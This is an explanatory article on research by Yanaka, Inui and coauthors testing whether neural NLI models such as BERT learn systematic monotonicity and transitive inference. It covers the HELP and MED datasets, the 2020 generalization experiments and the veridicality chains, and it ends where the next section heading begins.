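# Kentaro Inui and coauthors on whether neural models learn the systematicity of monotonicity inference

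## Monotonicity inference, systematicity and the first tests of 2019

Monotonicity inference is reasoning that replaces a phrase with a more general or a more specific one. For example, if some puppies ran, then some dogs ran, and if no cats ran, then no small cats ran. Between 2019 and 2021, the computational linguist Hitomi Yanaka, with Koji Mineshima, Kentaro Inui and other colleagues, used such inferences to test whether neural networks learn general rules from labelled examples or only patterns close to those examples. Yanaka is first author of the monotonicity papers and Inui is a coauthor. Inui worked at Tohoku University and the Japanese research institute RIKEN at the time. He is now professor of natural language processing at MBZUAI, a university for artificial intelligence in Abu Dhabi, according to MBZUAI's page *Kentaro Inui*. RIKEN AIP's page *Kentaro Inui* still lists him as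 a team director.

The tests use natural language inference (NLI). A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis is true in every situation the premise describes. Around 2019 the usual training set was MultiNLI, a crowdsourced dataset from 2018 with about 392,000 training pairs. The best-known model in the tests was BERT, a Transformer language model also from 2018. It learns first from large amounts of plain text (pretraining) and then from examples of one task (fine-tuning).

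### Upward and downward contexts

A position in a sentence is an upward context if replacing the phrase there with a more general one never makes a true sentence false. "Some" creates two upward contexts, one in its noun phrase and one in its verb phrase, so "some puppies ran" entails both "some dogs ran" and "some puppies moved". In a downward context, a true sentence stays true when the phrase is replaced with a more specific one. "No" creates two downward contexts. "Every" creates a downward context in its noun phrase and an upward one in its verb phrase, so "every person bought a movie ticket" entails "every young person bought a ticket".

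The behaviour of "every" follows from its meaning. Icard and Moss (2014) explain in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* that "every A is B" means that the set A is a subset of B. Any subset of A is therefore also a subset of B, and A is also a subset of any set that contains B. Other expressions create non-monotone positions, which support neither kind of replacement. For example, "exactly one man ran quickly" does not entail "exactly one man ran", since others may have run slowly, and the reverse inference fails too.

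When contexts are nested, their directions combine by a simple rule. Here a ≤ b means that phrase a is at least as specific as phrase b, and between sentences ≤ means "entails". A context f is upward if a ≤ b implies f(a) ≤ f(b), and downward if a ≤ b implies f(b) ≤ f(a). If f and g are both downward and g is nested inside f, then a ≤ b implies g(b) ≤ g(a), which in turn implies f(g(a)) ≤ f(g(b)). The two reversals cancel, so the combined context is upward.

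In general, each downward operator above a position flips its direction. Kim, Juvekar and Schubert, in *Monotonic Inference for Underspecified Episodic Logic*, follow 1991 work by Victor Sánchez Valencia and count the downward operators on the path from the top of the sentence's structure to the phrase. The position is downward if the count is odd and upward if it is even, including zero. If the path contains any non-monotone operator, the position has no direction.

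The count is easy to do on a sentence that Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) generated for one of their datasets in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*: "Few lions that hurt at most three small dogs walked." The phrase "small dogs" is directly under "at most three", which is downward. The whole relative clause is in the noun phrase of "few", which Yanaka and colleagues also treat as downward. The two flips make the position upward, so the sentence entails "Few lions that hurt at most three dogs walked." A lion that hurt at most three dogs also hurt at most three small ones, so the lions in the second sentence are a subset of the lions in the first. If only a small number of the larger group walked, no greater number of the smaller group did. The verb "walked" has only "few" above it, so it is in a downward context, and the sentence also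 entails that few of these lions walked slowly.

One step in this example is open to dispute because "few" can mean a small number or a small share, and the inference fails on the second reading. Suppose a hundred lions hurt at most three small dogs, five of them walked, and those five are the only lions that hurt at most three dogs of any size. Then only 5% of the lions that hurt at most three small dogs walked, but all of the lions that hurt at most three dogs did. Icard and Moss accordingly list "few" as non-monotone in its noun phrase and downward only in its verb phrase. Their example of a double reversal avoids the problem by using "no" and "without": "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food" entails "No aardvark without a sense of smell can find food."

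Semanticists also dispute how to classify words other than "few". Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, compared a rule-based program for spotting monotonicity operators with hand annotation of 200 sentences. About ten of the 25 disagreements concerned such disputed words, including "only" and "many". The rule for combining directions is exact, but the direction assigned to a word sometimes depends on which semantic theory is used.

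### Systematicity and productivity

Systematicity, the property the group wanted to test, takes its name from an older dispute about the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind cannot be a neural network of the kind then called connectionist. They began with productivity, the ability to handle indefinitely many sentences with finite means. Defenders of neural networks had replied that people lack this ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed that failure to memory limits and pointed out that other nested sentences, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, are easy to follow. But they conceded that an opponent might refuse to idealize people's ability as unlimited, so they rested their case on a weaker premise.

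That premise is systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily understand one but not the other, because they could learn any page without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain why native speakers differ by arguing that both sentences consist of the same parts, put together by the same rules, and that the mind's representations have parts in the same way.

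They extended the point to inference. A mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" will also infer P from "P and Q". The networks they had in mind represented the two premises with separate units that had no internal structure, and nothing in the design linked the two inferences. One could just as easily build a network that simplified premises with one, three or five parts and failed on those with two, four or six. They did not deny that a network could be systematic, but they complained that nobody had described a mechanism that would make it so.

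Philosophers have disputed whether this refutes connectionism, but experiments can test whether training on examples produces the systematic behaviour that a network's architecture does not guarantee. Monotonicity is well suited to such experiments. Its parts, the quantifiers and the kinds of replacement, are few and easy to list. A learner that has mastered "no" with one kind of replacement and "some" with several should manage "no" with the others. Relative clauses can nest without limit, which allows a test of productivity. Because the sign rule determines the correct answer, experimenters can generate as many labelled examples as they need.

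Another advantage is that downward inference exposes a shortcut. A system can do fairly well on ordinary NLI data by treating a hypothesis as entailed when all its words come from the premise. This shortcut fails on downward inference, where "no cats ran" entails "no small cats ran" even though the hypothesis is longer and contains a new word.

The group did not build training and test sets that separate known from unknown combinations until 2020. The two datasets from 2019 addressed the more basic question of whether models at the time could draw downward inferences at all and, if not, whether more examples would fix the problem.

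### HELP and the shortage of examples

Results on GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests, had already shown that neural models did badly on downward inference. Since the standard training sets contained few examples of it, the cause could be either the data or the models. In *HELP*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which by adding more such examples to the training data.

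HELP takes its sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a corpus annotated with grammatical structure and word senses. A program finds an operator such as "every", "no" or "if", identifies the phrases it governs and works out their direction. It then replaces a word with a more general or more specific one from the lexical database WordNet, or deletes a modifier or one half of a conjunction, and derives the label from the direction and the kind of change. Swapping the premise and hypothesis gives a second pair with its own label. HELP contains about 36,000 pairs, 21,192 of them downward and 7,784 upward. Automatic replacement produces some odd English ("You have no driving happening"), and when the group checked 500 pairs by hand, it judged 146 unnatural. It kept such pairs because the aim was to enlarge the training data.

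The group trained BERT and two older networks on MultiNLI, with and without HELP added, then tested them on GLUE's diagnostic problems. They measured the Matthews correlation between each model's answers and the correct ones, multiplied here by 100. A score of 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative score means that the answers tend to be the wrong way round. BERT trained on MultiNLI alone scored 50.4 on upward problems and -67.5 on downward ones. With HELP, it scored 67.0 and 29.8. The exact figures are rough because there were only 30 problems of each kind, but the 97-point rise on downward problems is unlikely to be due to chance, and both of the other networks also went from a negative to a positive downward score. Accuracy on MultiNLI itself barely changed (84.6% before, 84.4% after).

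The amount of data alone does not explain the improvement. The group also tried adding a much larger set of 500,000 generated pairs, which had several quantifiers in each sentence but did not replace words with more general or specific ones. This raised BERT's downward score only to -49.3.

Some problems remained hard even after training on HELP. The score on disjunction, sentences with "or", went from -6.1 to -4.1. Yanaka and colleagues looked at 68 problems on which every model had failed. In 44 of them, the hypothesis used only words from the premise but did not follow from it. For example, "He is either in London or in Paris" does not entail "He is in London". In another 13, the hypothesis added words to the premise and did follow, as when not wanting to keep entertaining people entails not wanting to keep entertaining people "who don't value my time". One would expect both kinds of error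 from a model that matches words. Because HELP contains some 21,000 pairs of these types, Yanaka and colleagues suggested that a lack of training data might not be the source of the difficulty.

### MED and the limits of the improvement

Thirty problems were too few to show what BERT had learned. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues therefore built a larger test set, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), for *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019). They again started from the Parallel Meaning Bank and computed the direction of each phrase, but this time crowdworkers replaced an underlined phrase with something more specific. This gave 15,339 candidate pairs, which were automatically labelled entailment if the phrase was in a downward position and non-entailment if it was in an upward one. Three workers then judged each pair.

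All three workers agreed with the computed label on only 3,354 pairs, or 22%. Workers could also mark a pair as unnatural, and some rewrites were nonsense ("Tom doesn't live in yes"), so the low figure doesn't mean that people rejected the logic in the other cases. Unanimous agreement was more common for downward candidates (28%) than for upward ones (15%). Still, downward inference takes effort for people too. In the reaction-time experiments of *Measuring the cognitive cost of downward monotonicity by controlling for negative polarity*, quantifiers that reverse entailment took extra processing beyond what was due to their being negative.

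The group kept the unanimous pairs, swapped premise and hypothesis where that gave a valid new problem, and added 1,314 problems from linguistics publications and older test sets. MED has 5,382 pairs, of which 3,270 are downward, 1,820 upward and 292 non-monotone. Choi notes in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) that these classes describe the position where the replacement happens, not the whole sentence. An "upward" item can therefore contain two negations.

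BERT's accuracy on MED, in per cent, was as follows:

| Items | Number | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All upward | 1,820 | 82.7 | 76.0 |
| All downward | 3,270 | 22.8 | 70.3 |
| Upward, doubly reversed | 240 | 74.2 | 28.7 |
| Upward with disjunction | 96 | 4.2 | 32.3 |
| Downward with disjunction | 138 | 80.4 | 40.6 |
| Downward with conditionals | 120 | 15.8 | 20.0 |

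With two possible answers, 22.8% is far worse than guessing. A system that treated every position as upward would get nearly all the upward items right and nearly all the downward ones wrong, and BERT trained on MultiNLI came fairly close to this pattern. Knowledge of word meanings did not solve the problem. KIM, a network with access to a database of lexical relations, scored 78.8% on upward items and 30.3% on downward ones.

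After training on HELP as well, BERT scored 76.0% and 70.3%. It seems unlikely that it had learned the rule, however, because its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7% on doubly reversed items, where two downward operators cancel, as in the sentence about the lions. Most likely, BERT had previously got these items right by treating everything as upward, which gives the correct answer when there are two reversals. Training on HELP then probably taught it to link operators like "no" to the opposite answer, so that one such operator flipped the prediction and a second did not flip it back. The training data did contain some double reversals, since one of HELP's published examples goes from "If there's no water, there's no whisky" to "If there's no facility, there's no whisky", a replacement under both "if" and "no".

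The results on disjunction support the same conclusion. "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" implies that not many have caught a cold. Here a downward inference makes the sentence shorter, and adding HELP to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy on such cases from 80.4% to 40.6%. Most downward inferences make the sentence longer, and BERT seems to have learned this association along with, or instead of, the logic.

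The improvement was also uneven across MED's sources. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 74.3% on the crowdsourced problems, but only from 56.6% to 63.3% on the problems from linguistics publications and older test sets. It fell by almost 14 points on the upward problems in this second group. The crowdsourced problems come from the same corpus as HELP, which may explain part of the difference.

Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on HELP examples of a single direction, in amounts from 50 to 5,000. Adding upward examples made it better on upward problems and worse on downward ones, and adding downward examples had the opposite effect. With mixed sets of 5,000, BERT's stronger direction switched from upward to downward once downward examples made up more than half of the set. A model that had learned how operators determine direction should not get worse at one direction as it improves at the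 other. In the main experiment, the large number of MultiNLI pairs probably softened this effect, and Yanaka and colleagues describe them as a buffer.

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment with "few". Every model failed on the same 394 MED problems, and 148 of these were downward inferences with "few", for example from "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers" to "Few of the books had some typical readers". When the group replaced "few" with "a few", which is upward, the correct answers changed but BERT's did not. BERT's answers also stayed the same when the group deleted "few". The ambiguity of "few" does not explain the failure in the example about books, because the replacement there is in the verb phrase, where Icard and Moss also count "few" as downward.

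### Data or model

BERT's starting point is easy to explain from its training data. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in the MultiNLI training set, about one pair in 5,000. In these pairs, the hypothesis follows because a phrase under a downward operator has become more specific. The operators themselves are much more common. Choi's program found a downward or non-monotone operator in a third of the hypotheses in MultiNLI's main development set, and 1,700 of the training pairs have "no" or "never" in both sentences. Yanaka and colleagues suspected that pragmatics helps explain why downward inferences are so rare, since people seldom draw a conclusion that adds a detail nobody has raised. Their example, from "I saw a dog" to "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", is strictly an upward inference, but the reluctance it illustrates is real.

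A model trained on only 77 downward examples among 392,000 pairs had little chance to learn downward inference, and the jump in accuracy after training on HELP shows that examples matter. But thousands of HELP pairs with modifiers and disjunction left the same errors in place, and accuracy fell on doubly reversed items. The MED paper suggested that neural models "might have limitations on their generalization ability". The 2019 evidence did not settle whether the models or their training data were at fault, because HELP had nearly three downward pairs for every upward one, and neither experiment controlled which combinations of operator and replacement BERT saw in training. A failure could therefore reflect a gap in the data, and a success could come from training pairs that closely resembled the test item.

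## The 2020 paper: four tests of generalization and their results

The 2020 paper, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, fills this gap by generating all its sentences from a small grammar. This let Yanaka and colleagues choose which combinations of quantifier, replacement and embedding depth appeared in training and which appeared only in the test. They left MultiNLI out of the main experiments because it has too few relevant examples.

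### How the grammar produces the data

In the grammar, a sentence is a noun phrase followed by an intransitive verb. A noun phrase is a quantifier and a noun, optionally followed by a relative clause. The relative clause contains another noun phrase, so clauses can nest without limit. "Some dogs ran" has embedding depth 1, "Some animals which chased some dogs ran" has depth 2, and each further clause adds one. The paper tests depths up to 5. The vocabulary has ten nouns, ten intransitive verbs, ten transitive verbs and eight quantifiers. Four quantifiers are upward ("some", "at least three", "more than three", "a few") and four are downward ("no", "at most three", "less than three", "few"). Each quantifier has the same direction in the noun phrase and the verb phrase, which rules out "every".

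A program turns each premise into a hypothesis by one of seven types of replacement. Four change a noun, for example from "dogs" to "animals", "small dogs", "dogs in the park" or "dogs which ate dinner". The other three change a verb, for example from "ran" to "ran quickly", "ran or walked" or "ran and barked". The sign rule then determines whether the pair is labeled entailment or non-entailment. Half of the pairs are entailments, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

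The group checked the labels by translating every pair into first-order logic and running the automatic theorem prover Vampire, which agreed with the label each time. This rules out mistakes in the program, but it can't settle the dispute about "few", because the translation of "few dogs ran", ¬∃x(few(x) ∧ dog(x) ∧ ran(x)), is downward in both positions by construction. The paper's table of sample sentences also contains an error. In the last sentence, at depth 4, the replacement is under one downward quantifier and three upward ones, so its position is downward, but the table lists it as upward. The entailment label beside it is correct.

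The group tested three models: an LSTM, which reads each sentence word by word; a TreeLSTM, which combines words along a parse tree; and BERT. They report averages over five runs. They capped the data at 300,000 training pairs and 20,000 test pairs because the number of possible sentences grows very quickly with depth.

### New combinations of quantifier and replacement

Let Q be the set of quantifiers, R the set of replacement types, and D(Q, R) all the depth-1 pairs that they produce together. The group picked one quantifier q and one replacement r and defined the smallest training set S1 and its test set T1 as

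S1 = D({q}, R) ∪ D(Q, {r})

T1 = D(Q without q, R without r)

The model thus trains on q with all seven replacements and on r with all eight quantifiers. Both sets include q with r, so the model sees 14 of the 56 combinations in training, and the test covers the 42 that involve neither q nor r. Suppose q is "some" and r is the change between "dogs" and "animals". The model can learn the direction of "no" from "No animals ran", which entails "No dogs ran". It can learn that small dogs are dogs from the examples with "some". It must then combine the two to infer that "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran".

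BERT scored around 75% on these unseen combinations, while the LSTM and the TreeLSTM were close to chance. The group then added one upward and one downward quantifier, each paired with every replacement, to the training set and removed those combinations from the test set. By the same count, the training set now covered 26 combinations and the test set 30. BERT reached 100%, or "nearly 100%" according to *ニューラルネットは自然言語推論の体系性を学習するか*, an earlier Japanese account of the experiments by Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020). The LSTM and the TreeLSTM improved as the group added more quantifiers but never reached that accuracy.

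The 75% may understate what BERT could do. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalization it requires. They treat the answer as the result of operations applied step by step up a tree, and show that a training set is fair if it includes every possible input to every operation. S1 falls slightly short of this. If r is the change between "dogs" and "animals", the training data pair every quantifier other than q with noun changes only. But half of the 42 test combinations change the verb, with an adverb, "or" or "and". To solve these, the model has to treat each quantifier as having the same direction for nouns and verbs, which happens to be true of these eight. If all combinations were equally common, a model that mastered the noun changes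 and guessed on the verb changes would score 75%. Inui and coauthors give no breakdown that would show whether BERT did this, but if it did, that would also explain why so few additional examples were enough for a perfect score.

All three models, including BERT, became significantly less accurate when the group made small changes to the sentences that don't affect the correct answer. The group put an adverb or a phrase such as "near the shore" at the start of both premise and hypothesis, or moved the replacement to the object, as in "Some tiger touched several small dogs". Accuracy fell further the more the structure differed from the training sentences. Yanaka and colleagues infer that the models tend to rely on the beginnings of the sentences. The added phrases may also have caused errors because of how they were used in training. In the published grammar, "near the shore" and "slowly"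 occur only as replacements, so in training they were always the difference between premise and hypothesis, whereas in the test they appear in both.

The paper gives these results only in a graph, but Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022) report exact figures from a later replication in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*. Trained on the same split, BERT scored 69.2% on the unseen combinations, 50.8% when an adverb opened the sentence and 49.3% when a prepositional phrase did. The replication used only 3,270 training pairs, far below the cap of 300,000. The Japanese paper gives 300,000 for every condition, but the published grammar can produce only about 61,000 different pairs at depth 1, so a set of 300,000 at that depth would have to contain many repeats.

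Feng and colleagues also gave BERT the direction of each word as an additional input, and its accuracy on unseen combinations fell slightly, to 65.4%. Their own system, which reached 95.1%, uses a neural network to classify how each phrase of the hypothesis relates to the premise, then combines the results with fixed logical rules. Its accuracy still dropped to about 61% when an adverb or prepositional phrase opened the sentence, so building in the rules did not solve the problem of new sentence structures.

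Yanaka and colleagues considered adding sentences with such openings to the training data, but thought the models would then have to be trained on every combination again. They did not try it. BERT reached 100% after seeing 12 more combinations, which is a reason to doubt that it would need them all.

### New quantifiers in embedded clauses

The next test moves to depth 2. The training data included all the depth-1 pairs, which covered every quantifier with every replacement, and depth-2 sentences with some of the quantifiers. The test data consisted of depth-2 sentences with the remaining quantifiers. For instance, the training data might include "some" and "no" in nested sentences but "few" only in simple ones, while the test data would include "few" in nested sentences.

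BERT scored slightly above chance, and the other two models scored at chance or below. Adding more quantifiers to the nested training sentences, one upward and one downward at a time, did not help. This result is more damaging than the 75% in the previous test because the models had already trained on sentences of this depth, with simple sentences that showed each quantifier's direction and nested ones that showed how directions combine. In simple sentences, BERT had needed only one more quantifier of each direction to handle all the others. If it had sorted quantifiers into upward and downward and applied the sign rule to the two classes, it should have succeeded here too.

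### Deeper sentences than in training

To test productivity, the group trained models on sentences of all depths up to a set limit, then tested them on deeper ones. The first four rows of the table show BERT's accuracy in per cent, including results that appear only in the paper's appendix. The last four rows show results from the localism test described below.

| Trained on | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
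|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 100.0 | 44.1 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| Depths 1–2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
| Depths 1–3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.9 | 53.5 |
| Depths 1–4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.1 |
| Depth 2 only | 36.4 | 100.0 | 47.6 | 61.7 | 42.6 |
| Depth 3 only | 49.6 | 49.8 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| Depth 4 only | 50.3 | 49.6 | 50.2 | 100.0 | 49.7 |
| Depth 5 only | 49.9 | 49.1 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 100.0 |

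After training on depths 1 and 2, BERT was well above chance at depth 3 and close to chance beyond that. The LSTM did about as well at depth 3 (75.4%) and the TreeLSTM did better (86.4%), but both were near chance at depth 5. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points for BERT and the LSTM at depth 3. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that all the models "fail to develop productivity".

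The main text does not discuss the result most favourable to BERT, its 89.1% accuracy at depth 5 after training on depths 1 to 4. BERT's accuracy one level beyond the training data rose from 44.1% to 75.2%, 77.9% and 89.1% as it was trained on more levels. The step from 77.9% to 89.1% is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the overall trend is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of productivity. Only BERT showed this trend. The TreeLSTM's accuracy one level deeper fell from 86.4% to 68.0% and then hardly changed (69.5%).

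The results also don't show that BERT had learned the rule. Someone who applied it by counting downward quantifiers would make no errors at depth 5, where there is at most one more to count than at depth 4. The new sentences may simply have looked more familiar to BERT, since average sentence length almost doubles from depth 1 to depth 2 (4.6 to 9.0 words) but grows by only about a third at each of the next two steps. Depth 6 would be the decisive test, because it is two levels beyond the training data and BERT came close to chance every time it had to go two levels deeper, but the generated data stop at depth 5.

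The difficulty of deeply nested sentences doesn't explain BERT's errors on them. BERT scored 100% at every depth when its training data included all five, so it had the capacity to handle depth 5 and lacked only the examples. Difficulty does matter for the TreeLSTM, which reached only 83.2% at depth 5 even after training on that depth. People may also struggle with these sentences, because two of the grammar's three kinds of relative clause put material in the middle of the sentence, as in "Some elephant no rabbit which touched a few dogs hit rushed". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed people's trouble with sentences of this kind to limits of memory, but the group did not test any people.

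Yanaka and colleagues also point out that BERT and the LSTM did worse on downward inferences than on upward ones, and take this as a sign that the models do not compute directions from sentence structure. At depth 3, BERT scored 71.2% on downward inferences and 80.5% on upward ones. The depth 4 figures cannot all be right, because each model's overall score is lower than both of the scores it averages. BERT has 85.8% on downward and 86.8% on upward inferences but 77.9% overall, and the LSTM has 76.9%, 81.1% and 59.7%. The published ACL version has the same numbers. The overall scores also appear in the appendix and in the Japanese paper, so the error is probably in the separate downward and upward scores.

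### Shallower sentences than in training

The fourth test concerns localism. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) call composition local if the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts, regardless of how those meanings were formed. Arithmetic is local because replacing (2 + 3) with 5 doesn't change the value of 14 − (2 + 3). If composition is global, the meaning can depend on the structure of the whole expression. For this distinction, Yanaka and colleagues cite *Compositionality I*, Pagin and Westerståhl's survey of stronger and weaker versions of the principle that the meanings of parts determine the meaning of the whole.

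The group reasoned that if a model judges a complex sentence through its smaller parts, it should also handle simpler sentences made of such parts. To test this, they trained models on a single depth (3, 4 or 5) and tested them on shallower sentences. BERT scored between 49.1% and 50.9% on these, the TreeLSTM between 49.0% and 51.8%, and the LSTM between 43.4% and 48.8%. All three scored 100% on new sentences of the training depth. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the models "fail to locally interpret their constituents".

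This conclusion depends on whether the test is fair to a model trained without any short sentences. Transformers can fail on unfamiliar lengths even when the task doesn't involve nested meaning. Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, trained small Transformers to edit strings of 11 to 15 characters. One model copied new strings of this length perfectly, but it correctly copied only 62.6% of strings of up to 10 characters and none of those with 16 to 20. Another model, which had learned to delete the last character, succeeded on 0.1% of the shorter strings.

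The comparison with BERT is imperfect because Variš and Bojar's models were trained from scratch to generate an output sequence, and their failures depended more on output length than on input length. BERT only chooses between two labels, and its pretraining included sentences of all lengths. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) found that Transformers could often generalize to shorter sequences, though longer ones remained a serious problem. They suspect that a Transformer learns the procedure together with the typical form of the training data, and often follows the form when the two conflict.

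Training examples from a single depth can also fit more than one rule. In the paper's printed examples of nested sentences from its data, the replacement always affects the innermost noun, so at depth 2 there are exactly two quantifiers above it. A learner that has every direction backwards, taking "no" as upward and "some" as downward, would still get every depth-2 example right. Two downward quantifiers have the same combined direction as two upward ones, and a mixed pair stays mixed when both are reversed. Training only on depth 2 therefore can't correct this learner, which would get every depth-1 example wrong. The same problem arises at depth 4, but not at depths 3 and 5 if the learner knows which phrases are more specific.

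The appendix may contain some evidence of this. After training on depth 2 alone, BERT scored 36.4% at depth 1 and the LSTM 25.3%. A score that far below chance suggests that the LSTM had learned something relevant but applied it backwards. BERT was also above chance at depth 4, where reversing every direction doesn't change the answer, and below chance at depths 3 and 5, though these scores varied by 5 to 10 points between runs.

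The ambiguity does not explain the main results. BERT also scored about 50% at depth 1 after training on depth 3, and at depth 2 after training on depth 4, even though a backwards learner would have been right in both cases. It had evidently learned something that worked at only one depth. It is less clear whether this was a failure of localism, because a model that relied on sentence length or word position would fail in the same way.

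Hupkes and colleagues avoid this problem in their own test of localism, which uses models that carry out nested string-editing instructions. A model first solves the innermost instruction, its answer replaces that instruction in the sequence, and the process continues outwards. The researchers then compare the final result with the model's answer when it processes the whole sequence at once. Any difference counts against localism, even if both answers are wrong, and the test sequences need not differ in length from the training sequences. None of the three architectures they tested was highly consistent. The method can't be applied directly to NLI because an NLI model outputs a label, which can't replace a phrase in a sentence.

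### Adding MultiNLI

Finally, the group mixed the generated data with MultiNLI to test whether the two would interfere with each other. BERT trained on MultiNLI alone was slightly below chance at every depth. Adding the generated pairs of depths 1 and 2 raised its accuracy to 100% at those depths and from 46.8% to 67.8% at depth 3. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell only from 84.6% to 84.4%, as it had with HELP, but the LSTM's fell from 64.7% to 39.7% and the TreeLSTM's from 70.4% to 63.0%. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have protected BERT from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new.

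Adding MultiNLI to the generated training data weakened BERT's generalization to greater depths. Its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 67.8% at depth 3 and from 55.0% to 46.8% at depth 4. According to Yanaka and colleagues, the models tended to change their answers on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise even though it contains a phrase absent from the premise. Such pairs contradict the word-matching shortcut that works on MultiNLI. But when training also included depth 3, adding MultiNLI raised accuracy at depth 4 from 59.7% to 73.4% for the LSTM and from 68.0% to 76.1% for the TreeLSTM.

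Yanaka and colleagues conclude from the results of the mix that some models "might have sufficient ability to memorize different types of reasoning" without interpreting monotonicity systematically. Memorization could explain BERT's perfect scores at the depths it trained on and its collapse when an adverb opened the sentence. It less convincingly explains the 30 new combinations BERT got right in the first test, or its 89.1% score at depth 5, because BERT had seen no examples of either in training.

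## Later tests by Inui and coauthors: chained inference, semantic parsing and arithmetic

The 2020 paper covered only inferences with quantifiers, so its results could reflect something peculiar to monotonicity. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) studied a more general ability, chaining inferences, in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*. Entailment is transitive, meaning that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. A model that has learned both steps should be able to combine them without having seen A and C together. Otherwise it has to learn every combination separately, and there are far too many for that to be feasible.

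### Chains of two inferences

The first step in each chain depends on a verb that takes a clause. "Know" is veridical, which means that "Jo knows that Ann and Bob left" entails "Ann and Bob left". "Hope" is non-veridical, since people can hope for things that never happen. The second step goes from the clause to another sentence, in this case from "Ann and Bob left" to "Bob left". The composite inference, from "Jo knows that Ann and Bob left" to "Bob left", holds because both steps do. It fails if "hopes" replaces "knows". It also fails if "or" replaces "and", because Jo may know that Ann or Bob left when only Ann did.

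The table shows the rule for each of the four cases and the accuracy (%) of people and of a BERT model trained only on the separate steps.

| Verb step | Second step | Composite | BERT, synthetic data | BERT, naturalistic data | People, naturalistic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | holds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| holds | fails | fails | 0.4 | 8.9 | 98.8 |
| fails | holds | fails | 99.4 | 100.0 | 44.9 |
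| fails | fails | fails | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Overall | | | 75.7 | 77.2 | 85.5 |

Transitivity guarantees only the first row. For example, "Ann and Bob left" entails both "Ann left" and "Bob left", even though "Ann left" does not entail "Bob left". The other rows are correct for these data because a phrase like "someone knows that" only adds information about somebody's state of mind, and the hypotheses are about other things.

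The group used 15 veridical and 15 non-veridical verbs, always in the form "Someone knows that ...". In the synthetic data, a grammar generated the second step from sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and a theorem prover supplied the labels. In the naturalistic data, the second step came from SICK, an older NLI dataset of image descriptions, with pairs such as "A boy was playing a guitar" and "A kid was playing a guitar". On new examples of the separate steps, BERT got 99.2% of the verb steps right in both datasets, and 100% of the second steps in the synthetic data and 89.1% in the naturalistic data.

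BERT predicted entailment for nearly all composites with a veridical verb and almost none with a non-veridical one. A program that used only the verb would get three of the four rows right and score 75%, which is close to BERT's overall result. Nothing in the training data contradicts this shortcut, since whenever a premise began with "Someone knows that", the hypothesis was the embedded clause and the label was entailment. The second row is arguably unfair by the standard of Geiger and colleagues, who require training data to be sufficient for the generalization under test.

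Additional training data helped BERT only to a limited extent. When the group mixed in MultiNLI, accuracy on the second row rose to 60.5% on the synthetic data but only to 22.3% on the naturalistic data. Yanaka and colleagues suspect that the larger gain came from a tendency to reject pairs that contain a negation. Varying the start of the premise ("Some economists know that ...") left BERT at 2.3% on the naturalistic second row. Flipping a tenth of the verb-step labels, to mimic how context affects such verbs, brought accuracy there to 17.9%.

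People made the opposite mistake. The group had crowdworkers rate 960 of the naturalistic pairs from 1 (definitely not true) to 5 (definitely true), and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as entailment. A majority of raters often accepted inferences such as the one from "Someone believed that a man is jumping off a low wall" to "A man is jumping a wall". Yanaka and colleagues suggest that people judge the embedded clause and pay little attention to the verb. The cutoff may have added to the effect, since a rater who thinks the belief is probably true could reasonably choose 4. BERT's perfect score on these pairs is not evidence of better reasoning, because a model can get them right by looking only at the verb.

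The group then added composite examples to the training data, one veridical verb at a time. Examples with four verbs brought BERT to 100% on the whole naturalistic test set, while the LSTM needed twelve. Accuracy also improved when the group left all separate examples of the second step out of training. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the models classify a composite by whether it resembles a pattern from training, rather than by chaining the two steps.

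The verb-only behaviour before this extra training supports their conclusion well, but the experiment with the missing step is weaker evidence. After a veridical verb, a composite has the same label as its second step, so even a model that does chain inferences could learn the second step from composite examples. The naturalistic data also combine the same 1,000 SICK pairs with all 30 verbs, so examples with four verbs could already contain the pairs that BERT was later given with other verbs.

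### Translating sentences into logic

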